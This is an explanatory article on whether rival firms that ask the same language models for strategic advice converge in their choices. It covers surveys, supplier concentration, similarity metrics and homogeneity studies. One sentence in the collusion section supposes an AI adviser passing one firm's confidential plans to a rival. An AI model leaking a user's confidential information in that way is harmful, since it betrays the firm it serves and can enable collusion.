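# Convergence of corporate strategies when competing firms consult the same language models

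## Why competitors may receive the same advice

Strategic convergence is a fall in the variety of competing firms' major choices about which markets to enter, what to sell, how to price it and where to invest. Economists and management scholars have long studied why rivals grow alike, and they usually attribute it to firms watching one another and hiring the same consultants. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have been another possible cause since about 2023. Managers now ask them strategic questions, and a few companies supply most of the models that businesses pay for.

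A strategic decision is larger than a routine one and harder to reverse. Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), a survey report from the research arm of a consultancy, applies the term to high-impact choices that commit significant resources, carry significant risk and shape a company's long-term direction. Market entry is one of its examples, and it will serve here too. Take ten regional grocery chains in the United States, each with enough money to open stores in one new city. At each chain the head of strategy asks a language model which city to choose. The leases will bind the chain for years, and its profit will depend partly on where the other nine go. (The chains are invented, and so is every number about them below.)

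### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually at random but weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of the random draw, the same question can produce different answers.

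A model can phrase the same advice in many ways, so the wording varies easily, but the recommendation may vary much less. If the model assigns a high probability to "Raleigh" when naming a city, most of the ten chains will receive Raleigh as the recommendation, even though the wording differs.

Those probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across a very large body of text (web pages, books, code) and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors. The model can then continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers use example answers, ratings and rewards to turn it into an assistant. This makes the kinds of answer that score well more probable, which is one suspected cause of the model giving a narrow range of answers.

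Two chains that use the same model can get the same advice without any contact with each other. The model's parameters are identical for both, so similar questions produce nearly the same probabilities for each possible answer. If Raleigh appears in 60% of the model's answers, six chains in ten will get that answer on average. Chains that buy planning tools from different vendors may still get the same advice, because both tools can run on the same model.

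Models from different makers can also give the same advice because their developers train on overlapping public text and use similar post-training methods. Some developers also train on the output of other companies' models. Current assistants search the web before answering, and separate searches for fast-growing cities may return the same few rankings. The advice may also match simply because it is correct. If Raleigh has too few supermarkets, any competent adviser will point out the shortage.

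Language models from different companies can share preferences. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) compared recommendations from OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek, a Chinese model. For GPT and Gemini, American entities filled more than half of the top five places in every topic except smartphones. GPT favoured American over European entities in all eight topics, and over Asian ones in seven. DeepSeek favoured American entities less, and for weekend getaways it preferred European cities. Three models are too few to show that nationality was the reason for the difference.

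*Web search in Latin America* (2026) cites earlier work in which models favoured sought-after, high-income cities when people asked where to travel, move or start a business. A supermarket chain deciding where to open a store would ask a more specific question, but a shared tendency to recommend prosperous, well-known cities could lead several chains to the same place.

Competing chains are less likely to receive the same advice when they include details about their own business. A model computes its probabilities from all the text it is given, including any documents the user has supplied. A chain that says its only warehouse is in Ohio should therefore get a different answer from a chain based in Georgia. A question without such details tends to get a generic answer.

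### How much executives consult models

Headline figures on AI adoption are of little use here because they do not show whether anyone asked AI about strategy. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, and payments data showing that 55.9% of a sample of US businesses paid for AI in September 2026.

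The best evidence on executives' own use of AI is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. In a typical working week, 28% of them did not use AI, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. The average was about an hour and a half. Among the British executives, the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year.

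Three of the four surveys were conducted through central banks, and the American and British panels verify their members' identities and don't pay them. Yotzov and colleagues note that paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors, who made up as much as 80% of respondents in one earlier estimate. But the question covered any use of AI at work, so the reported hour and a half could all have been spent on email rather than strategy.

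Knowledge at Wharton's *How are companies using gen AI in 2025* gives higher numbers, with 82% of more than 800 senior leaders using AI weekly and 46% daily. The two surveys are fairly easy to reconcile, because these leaders all worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and a few quick questions a day would count as daily use without taking much time.

The main evidence on strategy in particular comes from the Capgemini Research Institute, which surveyed 500 top executives in August and September 2025. Of these, 17% said they used AI as standard practice at several stages of strategic decisions, 42% used it for isolated decisions, and 31% were experimenting. Only 29% said its main role was to augment or challenge their strategic thinking, while most of the others used it chiefly for research or for emails and documents. These figures may overstate how many executives consult language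 models, because the survey also counted older machine learning, such as dashboards that predict quarterly earnings, and because Capgemini sells advice on adopting AI.

IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,000 chief executives surveyed between February and April 2026 were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input. This figure measures attitudes rather than practice, and IBM also sells AI. Together, the four surveys suggest that by early 2026 many executives at large firms occasionally used AI in strategic work, but few did so routinely. Given the British trend, the figures for the end of 2026 are probably higher.

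### Few suppliers, several models in each firm

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business use of AI, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of companies' spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. If each of the ten grocery chains picked one supplier at random in those proportions, any two chains would have about a 41% chance of sharing a supplier. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its figures don't measure shares of the market for strategic advice, since coding is the largest application in the data.

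The same companies lead on other measures, but in a different order. SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now* reports an Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 respondents. It found that in March 2026, 56% of enterprises used OpenAI's models and planned to continue, compared with 48% for Anthropic's Claude and 40% for Gemini. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, uses payments that American businesses made through the finance platform Ramp. In October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and none of these figures reveals much about how company leaders use the models.

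Against this concentration stands a much-repeated finding that most large firms now run several families of models. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, a commentary in Fortune, shows the share using three or more rising from 68% to 81%, in a chart credited to himself. The numbers come from Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, a January 2026 report by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm commissioned the survey from an outside vendor, and it invests in OpenAI, as the report discloses. The vendor questioned 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. It did not pick them at random, and the report warns that the sample may lean towards firms that are ahead in AI. A model on trial counted as much as a model in daily use. (A different 81% is also in circulation.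 It comes from the software company Dataiku, and it is the share of 600 chief information officers who expected to rely on two or more providers in 2026.)

The payments data support the general point despite these doubts. In Kharazian's sample, 56.8% of businesses paid for some AI in October 2026. The shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses must have paid both, which is half of those that paid for any AI.

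But a firm that uses several models may still get only one opinion on a given question. Wang and colleagues attribute the use of several models to their different strengths. Their respondents favoured Anthropic for software development and data analysis, and OpenAI for general-purpose chatbots. International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026) cites one report's estimate that the average organisation uses seven models, and a survey of 1,300 professionals whose teams route tasks by complexity, cost and speed. A grocery chain might use Claude to write code, a cheap open model to answer customers and ChatGPT to advise its strategist. The strategist would still get one answer about the new city unless somebody put the same question to another model, and a second answer helps only as far as the two models differ.

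Customising models could do more to separate firms. In the IBM Institute for Business Value survey, 39% of chief executives said their organisation relied primarily on pre-trained foundation models, the general-purpose kind that anyone can buy. They expected that share to fall to 13% by 2030, with half of organisations using a mix of general, custom and smaller specialised models. A custom model might still recommend the same city, however, since many custom models start from the same general ones.

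### From similar answers to similar outcomes

Even if the models agree on Raleigh, their answers to the ten questions would affect the grocery industry only through a sequence of four steps, each of which can fail.

1. **Outputs.** Similar questions bring similar answers. This fails if the chains supply different data, frame the problem differently or use models that disagree.
2. **Drafts.** The answers shape the memos that staff write. This fails if the strategist asks for twelve cities and prefers the ninth, or uses the model only to attack a plan that already exists.
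3. **Decisions.** The memos shape what boards approve. This fails if directors overrule the memo, or if the chain cannot raise the money.
4. **Outcomes.** Similar decisions lead to similar results. This fails if the first chain to arrive takes the best sites and the third finds none.

If six chains are advised to open in Raleigh, five might include the suggestion in a memo and three might sign leases. One of those three might prosper while another closes within two years. Chains can also have similar results after making different choices, since a recession would hurt them all even if they had chosen ten different cities.

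Executives' own accounts suggest that the third link is weak. According to Capgemini Research Institute, when AI contradicts their judgement, 1% of executives follow its recommendation, 16% override it, 27% take the matter to their team, and 56% go back to the AI to argue or rerun the analysis. I would not rely too heavily on these figures, because people tend to understate how much advice sways them, and the question covers only open disagreement. It leaves out cases such as a strategist who has not yet formed a view about Raleigh.

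When a firm consults the model also matters. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, asks AI about market trends at the start of planning, and once he and his colleagues have a draft, he has AI grade it and compare it with competitors' plans. Asking about trends first could narrow the options, and having the draft graded could pull a distinctive plan back towards the norm. Agreement between people and AI isn't enough to show that either has happened. The investment firm General Atlantic has a non-voting AI on its investing committee that agrees with the human members 80–90% of the time, but this may simply be because they have the same facts.

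### Imitation, common shocks and collusion

Suppose five of the ten chains announce stores in Raleigh in the same spring. Shared advice is one of at least four possible explanations.

The five chains may have copied each other. Imitation requires followers to see the leader's choice, so one chain would announce first and the others would move after they had time to react. Shared advice can lead to similar strategies even when every plan is secret and all five boards vote on the same day. However, outsiders rarely know which firms consulted a model or what they asked. Capgemini Research Institute found that many executives were uncomfortable disclosing their use of AI in decisions.

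Or the chains may have responded separately to the same event. If a large supermarket group goes bankrupt and leaves forty empty stores in Raleigh, five rivals will notice without a model's help. Economists call this a common shock. It should affect chains that never consult a model as much as those that do.

Collusion is an agreement between rivals to restrain competition, and in this example it would produce nearly the opposite pattern. Grocers who conspired over expansion would each take a different city, so that none of them faced a new competitor. Prices are harder to interpret, because ten chains could end up charging the same for milk through either a cartel or a shared adviser. The two cases differ in whether the chains agreed to do so. A model that answers each chain separately doesn't create an agreement, but an adviser that passed one chain's confidential plans to another could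 become the channel for one.

Real cases will involve a mix of these causes. A model may recommend Raleigh because the market leader has just gone there, in which case following the advice is a form of imitation, or because news of the bankruptcy influenced its answer. One way to find out whether the chains would have chosen differently with different advisers is to see what they do when a model changes. If a new version begins to favour Boise, and only the chains that use it shift towards Boise, neither copying nor local news explains the move very well.

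## How similarity among ideas, plans and decisions is measured

Researchers use several measures of similarity to tell whether competitors have grown more alike. Some count identical choices, some compare texts and some correlate mistakes. Two of these measures can rank the same data in nearly opposite order.

### Counting choices

The agreement rate is the probability that two independently drawn answers to the same question match. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare people with language models on twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Two people gave the same answer 14% of the time. Two runs of the same model did so 58% of the time, and two different models did so 37% of the time.

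For a group of $N$ members, of whom $m_r$ give answer $r$, the rate is

$$A=\sum_r \frac{m_r}{N}\times\frac{m_r-1}{N-1}.$$

Subtracting one keeps each member from counting as a match for itself.

The effective number of options uses nearly the same sum. Square the share $p_r$ of firms that choose each option, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_r p_r^2}.$$

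Economists use the sum of squared shares, called the Herfindahl index, to measure market concentration. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) explains that ecologists use the same sum for the chance that two randomly chosen organisms belong to the same species.

Suppose the ten grocery chains spread over five cities, with 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 in each. The squared shares add up to 0.22, and one divided by 0.22 gives an effective number of about 4.5 cities, which means the choices are as concentrated as an even split across 4.5 cities. If seven chains pick Raleigh, two pick Boise and one picks Tulsa, the effective number is about 1.9.

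| Chains per city | Largest share | Agreement rate | Effective number of cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 30% | 13% | 4.5 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 49% | 1.9 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 44% | 2.0 |

A 7–2–1 split and an even split between two cities have almost the same effective number, though a single city dominates only in the first. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, met this problem when they asked 15 models for metaphors about time. Among the answers that settled on one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, which might suggest two rival ideas. In fact 85% of those answers compared time to a river, and no other metaphor came close. The largest share is therefore worth reporting as well. (Schaeffer and colleagues used a version of the formula that gives rare options more weight. It would put the first two spreads in the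 table at 4.7 and 2.2, so effective numbers from different studies are not always comparable.)

Both measures also depend on which answers count as the same. Ballestero and colleagues had GPT-5 merge different names for the same thing, which is easy for colours but harder for strategies. If one chain picks Raleigh and another picks neighbouring Durham, a researcher could count one choice or two. Some newer measures, such as those in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), can count similar answers as partly the same, but somebody still has to decide how similar Raleigh and Durham are.

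### Comparing texts

Strategy memos rarely come as items on a list, so researchers often compare them through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that a model computes from a text in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. If each list is an arrow, the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mean pairwise distance is the average of one minus the similarity, taken over every pair of texts:

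$$\bar d=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-z_i\cdot z_j\right),$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, scaled to length one. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) applies this formula to research ideas that language models generated.

A shorter distance means that the texts are more alike in whatever the embedding captures, and that may not be the recommendation. Take three memos:

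- "Raleigh is growing fast and has few supermarkets, so we should open four stores there."
- "Raleigh is growing fast and has few supermarkets, but we should not open stores there."
- "Our next four leases belong in North Carolina's capital."

Two strategy recommendations can share most of their words but call for opposite moves, or be worded very differently and call for the same one. Embeddings can get such cases wrong. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), one embedding model scored a sentence as less similar to its paraphrase (0.82) than to its negation (0.94).

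Researchers can check what a similarity measure responds to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026), a study of programming contests, did this with 25 test programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. A measure based on word counts put programs with the same method but different names far apart (a distance of 0.75) and programs with different methods but the same names close together (0.10). An embedding designed for code did the reverse, with a distance of 0.03 when only the names differed and 0.27 when only the methods differed. A study of strategy memos would need the same kind of test, using memos that recommend the same city in different words and memos that recommend different cities in the same words.

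Similarity scores need a baseline too, because any two answers to the same question share a topic. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign that models were converging. Its baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which typically score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers that addressed the same question with different ideas. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. The model answers compared in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated questions implied.

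Text length also affects measured similarity. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With one popular embedding model, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. That rise is eight times as large as a shift towards uniformity that Liu had earlier reported among conservative Reddit users after ChatGPT's release. One of two models built for comparing sentences had the same fault. Comparing texts only with others of similar length removes most of the problem.

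Effective rank addresses a different question, which is in how many directions the texts vary. The embeddings form a cloud of points. If $p_k$ is the share of the cloud's variance that lies along its $k$-th main direction, then

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big).$$

Effective rank is 1 for a cloud of points stretched along a single line and 10 for a cloud that spreads equally in ten directions, however small the cloud is. Because it ignores size, effective rank can mislead. Of the twelve metaphor topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time was the least varied by average distance within each model but the second most varied by effective rank, because the answers were close to the river metaphor but differed from it in many small ways. When they asked the models to write as a startling poet, effective rank across all the models rose from about 44 to 120. The effective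 number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

### Correlated decisions and errors

If two chains consider the same hundred cities, the correlation between their yes-or-no decisions measures how closely their choices match. But competent advisers will often agree because they are right, so researchers prefer to compare mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two people who were both wrong would presumably also agree more than 33% of the time.

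Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events and subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from each forecast. The resulting errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between models. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range from earlier research on different questions. Part of the 0.77 arises because the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast. Even two forecasters who answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors on each event are identical.

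Researchers can rarely compute the error in a strategic decision, because only the chosen option produces a result. A chain that opens a store in Raleigh instead of Boise never learns how the Boise store would have done.

### Variety and the average

None of these measures shows whether the advice is good. Suppose a chain should open four stores. Recommendations of three to five stores vary little and are sound, while recommendations of six to fourteen vary widely but are all too high, a bias that more variety would not correct.

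A model's bias toward one option can increase variety. If nine chains would have chosen Raleigh and one Boise without the model, the effective number of cities is 1.2. If a model biased toward Boise leads four of the nine to switch, that number rises to 2.0. Someone who measured only variety would consider this an improvement, even though the model had changed four companies' decisions.

Another reason correlation misses a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low is that adding the same amount to every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. Spiro therefore reports the average error separately. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

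### What it takes to blame AI

Large US firms were becoming more alike in what they sold long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Nambiar, Rubel and colleagues (2021), in *Dropping diversity of products of large US firms*, studied the business descriptions in the annual reports these firms file with the securities regulator. They embedded the descriptions in three ways and found that diversity fell by 6% to 30% between 1997 and 2017, depending on the measure. A researcher who compared 2012 with 2026 might find a further fall and attribute it to ChatGPT when it only continued the earlier trend.

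Nambiar and colleagues argue that more than the prose of the reports became uniform, because the spread of firms over official industry codes, a measure that uses no text, also fell. They take the roughly 60% growth in report length as further evidence against standardisation, but given Liu and Shu's results, the extra length is a reason for caution about the text-based figures. The measured fall in differences between firms may be a poor guide to what shoppers can buy, since the method treats each firm as a single point and cannot detect variety within it. Hoberg and Phillips (2025), in *Scope, Scale, and Concentration*, found that US firms have widened their range of operations over the past 30 years. Firms that each sell more kinds of things could overlap more while the market as a whole offers just as much variety.

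Knowing the earlier trend helps only if it was steady. In Liu's Reddit data, conservative users' comments got shorter until 2022 and then levelled off. Fitting a straight line to the whole period before ChatGPT made this look like a sudden change. Starting the line in 2021 instead of 2019 reduced the estimated effect by about two thirds, and it was no longer statistically significant.

A comparison group helps separate the effect of AI from changes that affect users and non-users equally. Suppose the effective number of cities falls from 4.5 to 1.9 among chains that consult a model, and from 4.5 to 3.5 among chains that do not. Only the difference between the two falls, 1.6 cities, might be due to AI. Even that difference may have other causes, because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and adopters may already have been changing differently from other firms. If non-users copy users, the comparison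 will understate the effect. Assigning the advice at random would address self-selection but not copying.

People and models may also move in the same direction because both are approaching the truth. Spiro examined 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release and found that human forecasts had shifted somewhat towards what the models would later predict. After adjusting for movement towards the actual outcome, he found no clear influence of the models. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so this result is weak evidence that the models had no influence.

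All of these measurements require knowing who used AI, and what companies say is a poor measure of that. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on US banks, counts a bank as an adopter if its regulatory filing contains any phrase from a list that includes "digital transformation". *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) has better evidence because it uses usage records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies. Those records still omit rival models, personal accounts and tools that firms build themselves.

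### Changing samples, fashions and faulty detectors

An industry can become more uniform without any firm changing its strategy. If the three most unusual of the ten chains go bankrupt, the seven that remain will look more alike. Newcomers can have a similar effect, and they are common online. In both groups that Liu and Shu examined on the conservative forum, people who first posted after ChatGPT's release wrote 73% of the later comments. Researchers usually address this problem by following the same members throughout, as Burtch did when he repeated his analysis on contestants who had competed before ChatGPT.

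The effect of fashionable topics is harder to remove from measures of similarity. According to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on calls with investors. Those calls will share more vocabulary even if no language model wrote any part of them. Liu and Shu found a similar effect around major political events, when comments across a forum became more alike for a few weeks. Comments within the same thread did not, which suggests that people were discussing the same news rather than starting to write alike.

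Researchers without usage records often infer AI use from the writing, using detectors whose accuracy varies widely. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100% on academic texts written before ChatGPT. The better tools have improved a lot. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram seldom labelled pre-ChatGPT essays "AI", though they made many more mistakes when the researchers also counted looser labels such as "mixed". *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports almost no false positives when leading language models are used as detectors.

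False positives from AI-text detectors are especially harmful in research on similarity. A detector that misclassifies formulaic prose as AI output will flag texts that already resemble each other, making AI use appear linked to uniformity even when it isn't.

Even a perfect detector of AI prose would not show where an idea came from. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the detector Pangram flagged 64–80% of human-written abstracts that a model had lightly edited, and another detector, GPTZero, flagged 38–49%. A strategist who made a decision unaided and had ChatGPT tidy the memo could easily be counted as an AI user, while a rival who got the same decision from ChatGPT but wrote the memo without it would not.

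## Evidence that language models offer a narrower range of ideas than people

Experiments on this subject ask one model the same question many times, ask many models the same question, or compare people who use a model with people who don't. For the grocery chains, these correspond to all ten using ChatGPT, each using a different model, and ten strategists developing their own plans with a model's help. Ballestero and colleagues found that agreement was highest between two runs of one model and lowest between two people, which suggests that the choice of comparison matters. But they measured agreement on tasks like naming a city or a colour, which are much simpler than proposing a business.

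Most figures below are average distances between embeddings, so a higher figure means more varied ideas. They can be compared only within the same study, because researchers use different embedding models.

### One model asked many times

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful business evidence. In 2021, 50 MBA students at an American university proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers drew 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 write another 200, 100 without examples and 100 with six successful ideas from earlier classes as examples. The average distance between two ideas was 0.78 for the students, 0.59 for GPT-4 without examples, and 0.57 for GPT-4 with examples. The students worked before language models were in wide use, so they almost certainly came up with their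 ideas without one, which researchers can no longer assume of human participants.

Little of this gap comes from wording. When the researchers had a model rewrite all 400 ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap remained.

GPT-4's ideas were also better on average. College-age Americans rated how likely they were to buy each product, and the average was 40% for the students' ideas and 46% to 49% for GPT-4's. GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. A separate group of raters found its ideas slightly less novel. The student ideas that were least like GPT-4's tended to appeal less to buyers, so much of what the model missed was not very valuable. A single firm may therefore lose little by using a model with a narrow range of ideas, and the greater risk is that its rivals choose from the same range.

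Terwiesch and colleagues then reanalysed data from three other teams. Boussioux and colleagues had collected business ideas for a circular economy, which reuses materials instead of discarding them. They asked first for unmet needs and then for solutions. A person guided GPT-4, and in some conditions asked it for a different solution each time. Hubert and colleagues had asked about the consequences of unlikely events, and Stevenson and colleagues had asked for new uses for household objects.

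| Task | Model | Distance between human ideas | Distance between model ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for students | GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Circular economy: needs | GPT-4, guided by a person | 0.75 | 0.36–0.55 |
| Circular economy: solutions | GPT-4, guided by a person | 0.62 | 0.32–0.44 |
| Consequences of unlikely events | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| New uses for objects | GPT-3 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

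Models produced less varied ideas than people in every case. The gap was widest for ideas about the circular economy and nearly vanished for ideas about household objects. Terwiesch and colleagues suggest that the gap is wider for complex, open-ended tasks. If so, it would probably be wide for corporate strategy. But the studies also used different models, prompts and sample sizes, which could explain some of the variation. Boussioux and colleagues' data included only 54 human ideas and 30 from GPT-4.

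Comparing fifty people with one program is right for a question about competition, even though a single student who had to invent 200 products would start repeating himself too. Ten chains normally employ ten different strategists, and they might now all consult the same model.

Most newer models did better at the product task. The main experiment used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. A year later GPT-4 Turbo reached an average distance of 0.76, and in early 2025 Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek R1 reached 0.75, just short of the students' 0.77 in the same test. However, OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored only 0.50, partly because it proposed so many desk organisers. Terwiesch and colleagues tested nothing released after February 2025, so their ranking is weak evidence about the models that firms use at the end of 2026.

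These scores come from lists of 100 ideas, and a model's ideas vary more in a long list than in separate sessions. When the model writes its fortieth product idea, the previous thirty-nine are in its input, which makes repeats less likely. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o write only one idea per session, the average distance fell from 0.68 to 0.45, the lowest result for any method they tried with that model. Competing firms use the model in much the same way, because it answers each firm with no record of its answers to the others.

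But competing firms' prompts would differ more than the researchers' did. The one-idea sessions all used the same instructions. In another test, the researchers ran 20 sessions and gave GPT-4o a different invented person in each, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. The average distance rose to 0.76. If a grocery chain's circumstances have the same effect, the facts it puts in its prompt may separate it from its rivals at least as much as its choice of model does.

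Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of repetition outside business, *Artificial Hivemind*. They had more than 70 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, and they describe 25 of the models in detail. The requests came from real conversations with chatbots and included writing a motto for a social media page. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost the same level, 0.805, when they had newer models write metaphors on twelve topics.

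As the previous section explained, much of that similarity arises because all the answers address the same request. Jiang and colleagues also collected no human answers for comparison. Their best-known example of a repeated idea, comparing time to a river, goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to find out, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the "human" replies. *Artificial Hivemind* is therefore good evidence that models repeat themselves, but not that they do so more than people would.

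### Different models asked the same question

If each model were narrow in its own way, firms could avoid the problem by using different suppliers. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested whether models share the same narrowness by giving three standard creativity tests to models from seven makers and to 102 people recruited online. One test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork, another for a chain of words in which each follows from the last, and the third for ten words as unrelated as possible.

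Individually, the models were about as original as people, but their answers varied much less as a group. The average distance between two respondents' answers was 0.46 for models and 0.74 for people on the unusual uses test, 0.53 and 0.84 on word chains, and 0.67 and 0.82 on unrelated words. These differences ranged from 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, and researchers usually consider 0.8 large. The human baseline seems sound, since people who took the same tests in person before ChatGPT showed broadly similar variety.

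Part of the gap came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, which leave no room for differences in phrasing, the gap fell from 2.2 standard deviations to 1.1. They also compared five versions of Meta's Llama with the group of unrelated models. The average distances were nearly identical (0.441 and 0.445), so using models from different makers added almost no variety over using different versions of Llama.

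Jiang and colleagues also found considerable overlap between models from different makers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The bottom of this range is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured for answers that express different ideas to the same request, so some pairs of models may share little beyond the topic. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the number would be one if no two models gave the same ideas and about 22 if the models were interchangeable.

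The results of the product experiment are more favourable to using several suppliers. Terwiesch and colleagues mixed ideas from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in equal numbers. The average distance between ideas in the mixture was 0.76, not significantly below the students' 0.77. Given how varied each model's own ideas were, this implies that two ideas from different models were on average about 0.77 apart, as far as two ideas from students.

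The length of the lists is the most likely reason that models look so alike in one study and so different in the other. Terwiesch and colleagues sampled from 2,000 ideas per model, written 100 at a time, while Wenger and Kenett gathered one fairly short answer per question. Models may share their most obvious ideas and diverge only further down the list, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. If it is right, an executive who asks for three options will get something close to what rivals get from other models, but one who asks for a hundred may not.

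There is some evidence that models from different makers are becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 the unusual-uses test and Jiang's 100 requests. They sorted the models into nine periods by release date and compared only models from different makers within each period. On unusual uses, the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On Jiang's requests, which are more realistic, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The direction was the same in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, which varied the model representing each maker.

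Patel and colleagues did not control for answer length. Since longer texts tend to score as more similar, part of the decline could come from newer models writing more. The decline is compatible with the improvement Terwiesch and colleagues saw, because a new model can produce a more varied list than its predecessor that also overlaps more with competing models' lists.

Questions with numerical answers avoid the problems of embeddings. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compare 26 models' estimates of 25 quantities that matter in law with those of 500 people. Several of the quantities were commercial, such as a reasonable interest rate for a loan or the number of days a firm may take to accept a contract that sets no deadline. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but were more uniform. On some questions, the models applied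 a fixed rule where people used judgement. Each model answered every question 20 times, so the uniformity of the pooled answers reflects both individual models repeating themselves and different models agreeing.

*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contains the test material closest to strategy. Of its 81 short briefs, 26 ask for strategies, such as messages for a political campaign, and the rest ask for products, services or procedures. Five models from different makers responded to thousands of variations of these briefs, and Carichon and colleagues report that the models' ideas remained similar even when the prompts told them to avoid the obvious. The study did not compare the models' ideas with human ones, so it does not show that a group of managers would have offered a wider range.

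### People working with a model

Executives rarely adopt a model's first answer unchanged, and the studies so far don't account for what executives add or reject. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published the earliest well-known experiment with human users in 2024. Writers who could use ideas from a model produced short stories that readers judged more creative and better written, but the stories were more alike than those of unaided writers. In a field experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, first circulated in 2023, consultants who used GPT-4 also outperformed colleagues without it, but their product ideas were more alike.

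In 2023, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared essays that people wrote with help from two language models. The essays became more alike when people used InstructGPT, which OpenAI had post-trained on human feedback, but not when they used the older GPT-3.

Later research has largely confirmed that language models improve individual ideas but make ideas less varied across a group. Wenger and Kenett's results make it unlikely that this loss of variety is specific to OpenAI's models, which most early experiments used. But the March 2023 version of GPT-4 produced some of the least varied ideas of the models that Terwiesch and colleagues tested, so experiments from that time may overstate how much its successors narrow the range of ideas.

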